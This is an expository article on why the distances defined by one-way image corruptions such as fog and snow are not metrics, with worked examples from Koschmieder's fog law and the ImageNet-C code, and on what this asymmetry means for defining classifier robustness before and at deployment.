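# Fog, snow and other one-way image corruptions: why their distances are not metrics and what that does to definitions of robustness

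## How is the size of a change to an image measured?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as ship, frog or stop sign. Classifiers can mislabel pictures that differ only slightly from ones they label correctly, and robustness research studies how far a picture can change before its label does. Some changes are adversarial, meaning that an attacker computes them deliberately, and these are usually too faint to see. Others are corruptions, such as fog, snow and blur, which alter an image but not what it shows. In the survey *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) describe corruptions as visible distortions that, unlike adversarial noise, do not depend on knowledge of any particular model.

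Any claim about robustness needs a measure of how large a change is. For adversarial changes, researchers use an ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions between two images. Adding fog to a clear photograph makes it foggy, but adding more fog never makes it clear again, so the natural measure of fog depends on the direction of the change.

### Pixels, balls and the usual definition

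A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to each point x.

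Suppose a two-pixel image changes from x = (0.2, 0.6) to z = (0.5, 0.2), so the first pixel rises by 0.3 and the second falls by 0.4. The L2 distance between x and z is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, 0.4. Both belong to the Lp family, in which the distance is found by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. L∞ is the limit as p grows. The points within L2 distance ε of x fill a disc, and the points within L∞ distance ε fill a square. Mathematicians call both shapes balls of radius ε.

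The usual definition of robustness rests on these balls. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, write Bₚ(x, ε) for the Lp ball around x and call a classifier locally robust at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Bₚ(x, ε).

An adversarial example is a point in the ball where this equation fails. The radius ε, called the budget, is the largest change allowed. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) also requires the changed image to keep all its values between 0 and 1. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares the classifier's answer with the true label of x instead of with f(x), so a classifier that misclassifies x cannot count as robust there.

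The definition is still in use, for example in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which confines the attacker to an Lp ball. It has lasted because it is clear. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) describes the adversarial field's definition of robustness as the clearest available, and adds that people who study corruptions rarely use it.

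### What the axioms do for a ball

L2 and L∞ are both metrics. A metric is a distance d that satisfies three conditions for all points x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 only when x = y.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x). This is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). This is the triangle inequality: going from x to z directly never costs more than going through y.

The first condition means that a ball of radius zero around x contains only x. Symmetry means that if z lies in the ball around x, then x lies in the ball of the same radius around z. We can therefore say that two images are "within 0.5 of each other" without specifying which came first.

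The triangle inequality lets us add and subtract radii. Suppose a classifier gives one label everywhere within 0.5 of x, and z lies 0.2 away from x. Every point within 0.3 of z is then within 0.5 of x, so the classifier gives it that same label. A proof about x therefore also gives a guarantee, with a smaller radius, for every other image less than 0.5 from x.

The triangle inequality is probably the most important of the three conditions. *Center Smoothing* (2021), which presents a method for proving robustness when a network's output is a structured object rather than a single label, states which axioms its proofs use. The proofs still hold if two different points are at distance zero. They do use symmetry, but an asymmetric distance can be made symmetric by taking the sum or the larger of the distances in the two directions. The paper calls the triangle inequality "critical", although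 a version that holds only up to a constant factor is enough.

### Perturbation sets and directed distances

Robustness does not need a ball at all. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, attach to each image x a perturbation set U(x), which contains all the images that the allowed changes can make from x. An L∞ ball is one example. Their only condition is that U(x) should not be empty. They then score a classifier h by its robust risk,

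R(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ].

For each image x drawn with its correct label y, the count is 1 if h mislabels any member of U(x) and 0 otherwise. The robust risk is the average of these counts. When U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

This is general enough to cover weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that norm-bounded changes cannot capture how data varies in natural environments. It instead uses a model of natural variation G(x, δ), a function that takes an image x and a setting δ and returns the altered image. U(x) is then the set of images G produces from x as δ varies over its permitted range. However, someone has to supply G. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) argues that the successful defences all need a mathematically defined perturbation set, which has kept them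 from addressing more general, real-world changes.

A corruption with an adjustable strength also comes with its own measure of size. Write C_t(x) for the image that the corruption makes from x at amount t, with C₀(x) = x. The directed distance from x to x′ is

d(x → x′) = the least t ≥ 0 for which C_t(x) = x′, or ∞ if there is no such t.

If the corruption also involves a random pattern, such as where snowflakes land, the minimum is taken over the patterns too. The images x′ with d(x → x′) ≤ ε form the perturbation set for budget ε. This set is in a sense a ball, but because the distance depends on direction, there is also a second ball, made up of the images that could be corrupted into x within the same budget.

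A toy corruption on two pixels shows how directed distance differs from L∞ distance. Let C_t brighten both pixels by t, as long as neither passes 1. The directed distance from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.7) is 0.1, but the distance back is infinite because brightening never darkens a pixel. The L∞ distance is 0.1 both ways. For the pair used earlier, (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2), the directed distance is infinite in both directions. The perturbation set here is a short line segment starting at x, while the L∞ ball is a filled square centred on x.

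Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment, also uses distances of this kind. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from one state to another by the fewest decision steps that lead there. This distance can differ between the two directions when some moves are irreversible, and it is infinite when no sequence of moves leads from the first state to the second. It obeys the triangle inequality because a path from x to y followed by a path from y to z is itself a path from x to z, so the shortest path from x to z cannot be longer than the two together.

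Corruptions have no such guarantee. Applying a corruption at amount 0.3 and then at 0.4 need not give the same image as applying it once at 0.7, or at any other amount. It does for brightening, but for fog and snow it depends on their formulas.

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions. Eckstein, Miller and Życzkowski (2025), in *The max-type quasimetrics on probability simplices*, trace the idea to W. A. Wilson in 1931 and give examples such as travel through one-way streets and sailing with or against the wind. Their definition allows only finite distances, so the brightening distance, which can be infinite, is a quasimetric in a slightly extended sense. They also show that taking the larger of the two directions turns any quasimetric into a metric, a method that *Center Smoothing* also uses. This doesn't help with a strictly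 one-way corruption, because the distance between two different images is always infinite in at least one direction, so the resulting metric would put every image infinitely far from every other.

Authors use "quasimetric" and "semimetric" inconsistently, so it helps to check which metric axiom each one drops or loosens. Eckstein and colleagues note that some authors use "quasimetric" for a symmetric distance with a loosened triangle inequality. "Semimetric" is even less consistent. In *On the monotonicity of magnitude functions of negative type finite semimetric spaces* (2026), it means a metric without the triangle inequality. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) uses the same definition but warns of another, in which two different points can be at distance zero. In *Groups acting on semimetric spaces and quasi-isometries of monoids* (2009),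 a semimetric is an asymmetric distance, because "quasi" already has a different meaning in geometric group theory.

### "Not an Lp norm" does not mean "not a metric"

It is possible to give up Lp norms on pixels and keep nearly everything that makes a metric useful. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, do this with LPIPS, a learned measure of how alike two images look. They feed an image x to a neural network, collect the activations inside its layers, rescale them, and string them together into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is then

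d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

a plain L2 distance, only between features instead of pixels. Swapping the images changes nothing, so the distance is symmetric. The triangle inequality holds for the feature vectors and therefore for the images. At most the first axiom can fail, if two different images happen to produce identical features. Whether such a distance matches what people see is another matter, but its geometry is conventional.

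Marro and Lombardi mention in a footnote that the Lp formula is not subadditive when p is below 1, so it violates the triangle inequality. With p = ½, the distance from (0, 0) straight to (1, 1) is (1 + 1)² = 4, while the distances through (1, 0) add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Squared L2 distance violates the inequality too. The squared distance between black and white on one pixel is 1, but stopping at mid-grey gives a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

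This second failure is harmless because taking the square root recovers the L2 distance. Asymmetry is harder to fix when a change is possible in only one direction. If the distance is 0.1 one way and infinite the other, any rescaling that makes the two equal also removes the distinction between a small change and an impossible one.

### One foggy photograph

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship still shows a ship after fog is added, but the fog can move the image far in L2 distance. Kireev and colleagues measured the average distance at each of the five severity settings of CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of CIFAR-10, and found 2.81, 5.54, 7.18, 8.45 and 10.20. Researchers commonly use an L∞ budget of 8/255 on these images, which allows an L2 distance of at most 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. Even the lightest fog goes well beyond that on average.

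Enlarging the ball until it includes the foggy image would also let in changes that remove the object being classified. An L2 budget of 10.2 is enough to turn 34 pixels from pure black to pure white, because √(34 × 3) ≈ 10.1. That is about 3% of the picture, enough to paint over a small ship on the horizon. A classifier that gave the same label throughout the larger ball would still label the picture "ship" with the ship painted out.

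Muthukumar and colleagues make the same argument with a photograph of a rose hip. They alter it in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255, nearly the maximum. The photograph still shows a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, but the fourth alteration turns it into an image of another class. Because all four changes are the same size, no limit on L∞ size can allow the three harmless ones and exclude the harmful one.

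This also happens with changes other than fog and blur. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation, which a person would hardly notice, can produce a large Lp distance. An extreme case is a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, which gives an L2 distance of about 55.4, the largest possible between two images of this size.

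Pixel norms can still be useful for corruptions, because training against tiny pixel changes can help with large visible ones if the size limit is right. Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial examples from small L∞ balls and tested them on all fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose from 74.5% with standard training to 82.7% with a radius of 1/255, even though most of the corrupted images lie far outside a ball that small. With the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly worse than with standard training. On fog and reduced contrast, however, every method they compared did worse than standard training.

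## Why do fog and snow break the rules of a distance?

Fog and snow both break symmetry. The standard physical formula for fog obeys the triangle inequality exactly, but the fog and snow in the best-known corruption benchmark violate it. Part of this violation comes from how the benchmark numbers its settings, and a different way of counting removes that part.

### One pixel in fog

Simulations of fog usually start from Koschmieder's law, an optical model of how light from a scene fades on its way to the camera while the fog adds light of its own. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it to turn clear-weather driving photographs into foggy ones. For each pixel,

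I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βz).

- J is the pixel's value in the clear image, and I is its value in fog.
- z is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- β, the scattering coefficient, is the density of the fog.
- t, the transmission, is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. It is 1 in clear air and falls towards 0 as the fog thickens or the object moves away.
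- A, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself.

In white fog (A = 1) with βz = 0.5, t = 0.607, so a dark pixel with J = 0.2 becomes I = 0.2 × 0.607 + 0.393 = 0.515. Applying the same fog again raises the pixel to 0.515 × 0.607 + 0.393 = 0.706. A single fog of twice the density, with βz = 1 and t = 0.368, also raises the original pixel to 0.2 × 0.368 + 0.632 = 0.706.

The agreement is exact, as a rearrangement of the formula shows:

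A − I = (A − J)·t.

Fog multiplies the gap between a pixel and the fog's own brightness by t. Two fogs with densities β₁ and β₂ multiply it by exp(−β₁z) × exp(−β₂z) = exp(−(β₁ + β₂)z), so their densities add at every pixel, whatever its distance z. If we measure the amount of fog by β, going through an intermediate image takes exactly as much fog as going directly, so the triangle inequality holds.

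To return from 0.515 to 0.2, the gap has to grow from 0.485 to 0.8. That needs t = 1.65, or βz = −0.5, and no fog has a negative density, so the directed distance back is infinite. The distance for physical fog satisfies every metric axiom except symmetry, which makes it a quasimetric in the extended sense that allows infinite values.

This result holds only if A and z stay the same from one fog to the next. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which adds fog to street scenes with the same model, assumes one value of A for the whole image and notes that this is generally valid only in daytime. Suppose a white fog with A = 1 is followed by an equally dense grey fog with A = 0.5. For a pixel with βz = 0.5 in each fog, the two together act like a single fog of brightness 0.69. For a pixel twice as far away, that brightness is 0.63. A photograph contains many depths,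 so in general no single fog of uniform brightness reproduces the pair.

Software can break the condition too. Mohamed and Huang estimate depth and atmospheric light from the photograph, so a second run on the foggy photograph may produce different estimates. If it does, the densities no longer add exactly.

A minimum density does not break the triangle inequality, because the sum of two permitted densities is also permitted. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, so *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* keeps β at or above 0.002996 per metre. The only odd effect is that a ball with a budget below 0.002996 contains just the original image. At the minimum density, the pixel in the worked example, with βz = 0.5, shows something about 167 metres away.

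### A one-way rule and lost information

The return distance can be infinite for two quite different reasons. In the worked pixel, the fog destroyed nothing. Solving the formula for J gives

J = A − (A − I)·exp(βz),

and anyone who knows A, β and z recovers 0.2 exactly. The way back is closed only because the list of allowed changes contains fog of positive density and no opposite change.

Snow can destroy information. The standard example comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying fifteen types of corruption, each at five severities, to photographs from the ImageNet collection. The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code. Its snow function first whitens the whole picture, then adds flakes, and finally cuts every value above 1 down to 1.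 At severity 5, the whitening turns a grey pixel of value g into

0.55g + 0.45(1.5g + 0.5) = 1.225g + 0.225.

A pixel of 0.7 becomes 1.08 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.33, and both are then cut to 1.0, even where no flake falls. Every grey above about 0.63 ends up pure white. At severity 1 the threshold is about 0.82. Two clear images that differ only in such pixels can turn into the same snowy image, and no function can map that image back to both. A restoration program can only guess the missing values from neighbouring pixels.

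Snow is also one-way. Whitening and flakes can only raise pixel values or leave them unchanged, so no snow corruption can undo even a light snowfall on a dark picture where no pixel reaches 1.

Dense fog also destroys information once a computer stores the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, applies the fog equation to pixel values between 0 and 1, then converts them back to the usual 8-bit range of 256 grey levels. At a transmission of t = 0.01, the range from black to white shrinks to 0.01 × 255 = 2.55 levels. In white fog, rounding to whole levels leaves only the four values from 252 to 255, and about a hundred neighbouring levels of the clear image all become 253. This transmission corresponds to βz = 4.6, which is the value for an object about 154 metres away when visibility is 100 metres.

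Rounding also slightly disturbs the triangle inequality. In 8-bit images, applying white fog with βz = 0.5 twice takes a pixel from level 15 to 109 and then to 166, while applying fog once with βz = 1 takes it from 15 to 167. If the directed distance requires an exact match, this difference of one grey level is enough to make the double fog differ from the single one. Hendrycks and Dietterich also save the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds another small change. It is sensible to calculate with unrounded pixel values, or to treat images within a grey level or so of each other as equal. The derivations below ignore rounding and compression.

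### Would allowing dehazing restore symmetry?

If we allow negative values of β in the idealised fog and measure their distance as |β|, the distance is the same in both directions, and the triangle inequality still holds because |β₁ + β₂| ≤ |β₁| + |β₂|. Images that neither fog nor dehazing connects remain infinitely far apart in both directions.

The old distance measures what fog could do to a picture, while the new one measures the difference in fog density between two pictures of the same scene. The new distance may be more useful for someone whose test images are already foggy, since fog can thin as well as thicken. It changes little for a clear photograph, because removing fog from one can produce invalid pixel values. Dehazing the pixel of 0.2 by βz = −0.5, for example, gives 1 − 0.8 × 1.65 = −0.32, which is darker than black.

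Dehazing does not help when the corruption has destroyed information. Dense 8-bit fog and saturated snow have no inverse to add to the list, whatever weight we might give it.

Practical dehazing does not invert the fog equation either. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) photographs test images through artificial fog in an acrylic chamber with a fog path of 114 millimetres, so z is known. But the study uses the fog equation only to motivate its simulator and does not estimate a transmission from its image pairs, because it had no independent calibration of the display, the camera's response, the exposure or the brightness of the fog. If A and β are uncertain in a laboratory chamber, they are surely uncertain on a road. A network trained to remove fog produces a plausible clear picture, but unless that picture matches the original pixel for pixel, the network has moved the image to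 a third point instead of back to the original.

### The fog formula in ImageNet-C

The benchmark's fog is simpler than the physical kind in one respect and messier in another. In the code that YAMLE reproduces, the formula is

I = (J + cP)·m/(m + c).

Here c is the strength of the fog, P is a random cloudy pattern with values from 0 to 1, and m is the largest pixel value in the image. Most well-exposed photographs contain at least one value at or near 1. With m = 1, the formula becomes

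I = J·1/(1 + c) + P·c/(1 + c).

This is the fog equation again, with t = 1/(1 + c) and the pattern P in place of the uniform brightness A. Depth has disappeared, so the fog dims a nearby fence as much as a distant hill. The share of the original contrast that survives is 1/(1 + c). The constants depend on the size of the image:

| Severity | c, ImageNet size | Contrast left | log(1 + c) | c, CIFAR size | Contrast left | log(1 + c) |
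|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Severity evidently does not measure fog density. On ImageNet images, severities 3 and 4 have the same c and differ only in a second constant, which makes the pattern rougher at fine scales. The heaviest fog for CIFAR images is only as strong as the lightest for ImageNet images.

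If we apply severity 1 fog twice to an ImageNet photograph, with the same pattern both times and m = 1 throughout, each application leaves 0.4 of the contrast, so together they leave 0.16. A single fog with the same effect satisfies 1/(1 + c) = 0.16, so c = 5.25. If we use c as the distance, the two steps add up to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 but the single step is 5.25, which violates the triangle inequality.

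The size of the failure follows from a line of algebra. Two fogs of strengths c₁ and c₂ combine into one of strength c, where

1 + c = (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂) = 1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂.

The direct route is always c₁c₂ longer than the detour. This excess hardly matters for very light fogs, but the ImageNet constants start at 1.5.

Using the severity number as the distance is worse still. Two applications of severity 1 leave 0.16 of the contrast and give a total distance of 2. But even severity 5 leaves 0.25, so no single setting reaches 0.16 and the direct distance is infinite. Capping the settings can break the triangle inequality for a corruption that would otherwise obey it. It is better to allow every strength when defining the distance, and then limit the strength through the budget.

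Measuring severity by physical density avoids some of this. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests driving systems with fog from a scattering model at densities of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5. If those numbers are values of β, and depth and atmospheric light stay fixed, then applying severity 1 followed by severity 2 gives exactly severity 3 (0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5). Applying severity 2 twice gives a density of 2.4, which is still above the scale's maximum.

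### What a change of scoring can repair

The failure with c = 5.25 comes from the units. Fogs combine by multiplying their values of 1 + c, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If the cost is log(1 + c), each severity-1 fog has cost 0.916, and the single fog with c = 5.25 has cost log 6.25 = 1.833, exactly the sum. The new cost ranks fogs in the same order and changes only the spacing between them. It is also the natural physical quantity, because t = 1/(1 + c) and so log(1 + c) equals −log t, which is βz in the fog equation.

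The actual code is more complicated, for two reasons. The first is that the maximum m can change. After the first fog, the brightest pixel stays at 1 only if the peak of the pattern falls on a fully white pixel. If the maximum drops to 0.9, the second fog multiplies the contrast by 0.9/(0.9 + 1.5) = 0.375 instead of 0.4. Together, the two fogs then leave 0.15 of the original contrast, and a single fog would need c = 5.67 to match that. The strength of a combination therefore depends on the picture as well as the two settings.

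Random patterns cause the other difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a separate cloud for every image with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing random landscapes that fills in a coarse grid and then adds smaller and smaller variations. Two fogs with c = 1.5 and different patterns P₁ and P₂ give

0.16J + 0.24P₁ + 0.60P₂ = 0.16J + 0.84·(0.29P₁ + 0.71P₂).

To match this with one fog, we need a single pattern equal to the mixture in brackets. The code rescales each pattern so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. The mixture reaches 1 only if both patterns have their highest points at the same pixel, and 0 only if both have their lowest points at the same pixel. Usually neither happens, so the code cannot produce the mixture. Choosing another value of c does not help unless the new pattern contains a faint copy of the photograph to make up the difference. When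 no single fog matches, the direct distance is infinite although the detour is finite, and this remains true if we define the distance as some other function of c.

The remedy is to enlarge the set of permitted patterns to include all their weighted averages. The mixture is then permitted, and log(1 + c) again satisfies the triangle inequality as long as m = 1. This changes the definition only slightly, but the resulting fog is not quite the same as the benchmark's.

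Changing the score cannot restore symmetry. A score assigns a number to each change in a family but cannot add a missing change, so the return distance stays infinite for every function of c.

### Snow has no single amount

Fog has one number for its strength, but snow in the benchmark code has seven constants per severity. They set the average and spread of the random values that become flakes, the factor by which the code enlarges them, the threshold below which it erases them, the length and softness of the streaks, and a weight w for how much of the original image to keep. Between severities 2 and 3 on ImageNet images, w stays at 0.7 and only the flakes change. The severity number is more a position in a list than a quantity, so the directed distance needs some way to combine the constants into one number.

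Even the whitening step, with no flakes at all, fails to compose. For a channel value x in a pixel whose grey level is Y, the code computes

w·x + (1 − w)·max(x, 1.5Y + 0.5).

For a pure grey pixel, x and Y are equal, and the formula multiplies g + 1 by 1 + (1 − w)/2. Repeated whitening multiplies these factors together, as repeated fog does. Taking a logarithm would fix the distances here too, until pixels saturate.

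With colour, however, two light whitenings may not equal any single heavier one. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.3 and a grey level of 0.2, so red exceeds grey by 0.1. Whitening with w = 0.8, the severity-1 value, raises the grey level to 0.32 and shrinks the red excess to 0.08. A second application gives a grey level of 0.452 and an excess of 0.064. Getting that excess in one step requires w = 0.64, which gives a grey level of only 0.416. Getting the right grey level requires w = 0.58, which gives an excess of 0.058, so no single w produces both values.

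The flakes are another obstacle because the code blurs them into streaks along one random direction each time it applies snow. Applying snow twice usually leaves streaks in two directions, which a single application cannot do. The second application also whitens the flakes from the first. This form of snow therefore breaks the triangle inequality in a way that changing the severity numbers cannot fix.

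### The general rule

Two conditions underlie these cases, one for each axiom. Let C_α be a family of changes with settings α, and let κ(α) ≥ 0 be the size assigned to each setting. The directed distance from x to y is the smallest κ(α) among the settings that turn x into y.

The triangle inequality holds if any two changes in a row equal a single change from the family that costs no more than the two combined. Suppose α takes x to y at the lowest cost, and β takes y to z at the lowest cost. Then some γ in the family takes x to z directly, and d(x → z) ≤ κ(γ) ≤ κ(α) + κ(β) = d(x → y) + d(y → z). If either step is impossible, the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality still holds.

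The distance is symmetric if every change in the family has an inverse of the same size that is also in the family. Any route from x to y can then be reversed to give a route of the same size from y to x.

The first half of the first condition already has a place in the literature. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, sort image transformations by whether for any settings α and β there is a γ with

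φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

This is closure under composition. They call a transformation "resolvable" if it passes, and their list includes brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur. Rotation and scaling fail because of the pixel grid. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on another pixel, so the computer has to interpolate. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 interpolates twice, while rotating by 30 interpolates once.

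Closure alone does not give the triangle inequality, because it does not restrict cost. For example, fog with one fixed pattern and m = 1 is closed, but it breaks the inequality when c is the cost. The cost condition lets us distinguish a corruption with badly chosen units from one like benchmark snow. We can rescore the first, but for snow the single change we need does not exist.

Whether a corruption has an inverse is a separate question. When an image is shifted sideways, the pixels that leave one edge can be brought back at the other. Two such shifts combine into another, and each has an opposite of equal length, so the length of the shift in pixels gives a metric on the images that shifts connect. If the program instead fills the vacated edge with black, the pixels that leave the image are lost. Shifting back doesn't restore them, so the distance is no longer symmetric.

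### Fog followed by snow

Weather effects can also combine. Suppose white fog with βz = 0.5 covers a picture with two pixels, (0.2, 0.6), at the same depth. The fog changes the picture to (0.515, 0.757), and a snowflake then adds 0.2 to the second pixel, giving (0.515, 0.957).

Fog alone cannot produce this picture from the original. It would have to shrink the first pixel's gap from white to 61% of its size and the second pixel's to 11%, but fog shrinks both gaps by the same factor when the pixels are at equal depth. A single snowflake cannot produce it either, because it leaves the other pixel unchanged. If the directed distance counts only pure fog or pure snow, the direct distance is infinite, while the distances to and from the foggy picture have a finite sum. The triangle inequality therefore fails, although fog on its own satisfies it.

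Adding "fog, then snow" as a third kind of change does not complete the list, because the order matters. If the flake falls first, the second pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.8, and the fog then takes it to 0.879. If the fog comes first, the pixel ends at 0.957, because snow in front of fog is brighter than snow seen through it. We would also need to add snow-fog, fog-snow-fog, snow-fog-snow and so on without end.

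The standard repair is to accept all of these sequences at once. Define the distance from x to y as the lowest total cost of any chain of steps

x → x₁ → x₂ → … → y,

where each step is one allowed change. If longer chains keep getting cheaper, take the limit. The triangle inequality now holds automatically, because joining two chains end to end makes another chain.

The fewest-steps distance of Steccanella and colleagues is the special case in which every step has weight 1. They prove that it is the largest distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and is at most 1 for a single step. The same argument works for unequal weights. If a distance satisfies the inequality and never exceeds the weight of a single step, it cannot exceed the total weight of any chain between the same two points. Using the minimum-weight chain therefore reduces the original weights only as much as the inequality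 requires.

The mathematics does not settle how much snow to treat as equivalent to a given density of fog, and someone still has to find the chain with the smallest total distance. With finitely many states, finding that chain is a shortest-path problem, which the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves exactly, but Steccanella and colleagues note that the direct approach becomes infeasible when the states are continuous. It is hardly more feasible for digital images, even though they are finite in number, because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-sized images, a number with about 7,400 digits.

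### What the chains cost

Chains can only make distances shorter, so the ball for a given budget can only grow. For fog with the raw cost c, a fixed pattern and m = 1, one application within a budget of 3 leaves at least 25% of the contrast. Splitting the budget into two fogs of 1.5 leaves 16%, three fogs of 1 leave 12.5%, and ten fogs of 0.3 leave about 7%. As the steps get smaller, the remaining contrast approaches exp(−3), or 5%. At that contrast, the whole scene in an 8-bit image fits into about 13 of the 256 grey levels.

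A chain of tiny fogs can have the same effect as a single fog of strength c, and as the fogs get smaller and more numerous, their total strength falls towards log(1 + c). No chain can have a lower total, so minimising over chains gives the same rescoring as before, without anyone having to spot the logarithm. A budget chosen for the strength of a single fog does not carry over to this new distance. Someone who chose 3 because a single fog at c = 3 still looked recognisable cannot assume the same of the larger ball, and would need a budget of log 4 = 1.39 to restore the old limit on contrast.

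When fog and snow are combined, the ball also includes every mixture of the two that fits the budget, applied in any order. Some of these mixtures are worth including, because fog and snow do occur together in real weather. Others are long alternations of faint fog and light snow that no storm would produce and that may hide the object completely.

### When zero does not mean unchanged

All of this assumes that a setting of zero leaves the image unchanged. This is true for fog, since the formula returns J when c = 0, but it may not be true for some artificial attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines the perturbation set of an attack A as all images A(x, δ) for which the norm of δ is at most ε. The budget ε limits the attack's internal variables, not the change to the image. The paper's Glitch attack greys out the image and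 splits it into bars before shifting the colours. Prison lays grey bars across the image and optimises only the pixels inside them. Kaleidoscope overlays randomly coloured polygons, then adjusts the colours and borders.

If these fixed alterations remain when δ = 0, the first axiom fails. The altered image is at distance zero from x although it is a different picture, and x may not belong to its own ball. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that Kaleidoscope at random settings, before any optimisation, lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from 75.2% on clean images to 6.3%. This shows that much of the damage needs no search for a harmful δ, but it does not prove that the polygons alone are responsible, because a random setting is not a zero setting.

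Defining distance as the smallest total over chains of steps makes such an attack worse. If adding one layer of polygons has distance zero, so does adding ten, and a chain of these steps can cover the whole picture at distance zero. Before chaining steps, one has to assign a distance to the fixed alteration as well as to δ.

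## What does a ball of perturbations mean when distance has a direction?

For fog, "the images within 0.5 of x" could mean either the images that x can turn into with up to that much fog or the images that can turn into x with up to that much fog. For a metric, these two sets are the same.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, give each set its own symbol. As before, U(x) contains all the images that the allowed changes can make from x. Its inverse,

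U⁻¹(z) = {x : z is in U(x)},

contains all the images from which those changes can make z. When a budget ε limits the changes, U(x) is the forward ball around x, and U⁻¹(z) is the backward ball around z. An image w lies in the forward ball around z if d(z → w) ≤ ε, and in the backward ball if d(w → z) ≤ ε. For a metric these two distances are equal, so the balls coincide. Only symmetry matters here. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, point out that U = U⁻¹ for every symmetric perturbation set, and Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, give Lp balls as the example.

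### Both balls around one foggy picture

In the previous section, white fog turned the two-pixel picture (0.2, 0.6) into (0.515, 0.757). We call the foggy picture z and write s for the amount of fog, which is its density times the distance to the scene. Here s = 0.5, and both pixels are at the same depth.

With a budget of 0.5, the forward ball around z is a line of increasingly foggy pictures from z to (0.706, 0.853). The backward ball is a line of increasingly clear pictures from z to (0.2, 0.6), and the two lines share only z.

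The two balls can also differ in size. With a budget of 1, the forward ball extends to (0.821, 0.911), which uses the whole budget. The backward ball stops at (0, 0.5), at a distance of only 0.72, because removing more fog would make the first pixel darker than black. So the darkest pixel in a picture limits how much fog the picture can already contain.

### Before deployment and at deployment

Someone testing a classifier f before deployment has a clean image x and wants to know whether corruption could change its label. The condition is

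f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in U(x).

Someone using the classifier in bad weather has only a corrupted image z. The clean image is unknown, and the question is whether the label of z can be trusted to match it. That condition is

f(x) = f(z) for every x in U⁻¹(z).

With a metric, we can handle both cases by checking the ball around the image we have, z. If an attacker produced z by moving the original by at most 0.5, then the original is also within 0.5 of z, because a metric is symmetric. So if the label is constant within 0.5 of z, the original has the same label as z.

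This procedure fails for fog at deployment. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "pedestrian" when the first pixel is below 0.4 and "empty road" otherwise. It labels the clean picture (0.2, 0.6) "pedestrian" and the foggy picture z "empty road". Every foggier version of z has a first pixel above 0.515, so the label is "empty road" throughout the forward ball, whatever the budget, and z passes the check even though fog has already hidden the pedestrian. With a budget of 0.5, z correctly fails a check of the backward ball, because that ball contains the clean picture, which has a different label.

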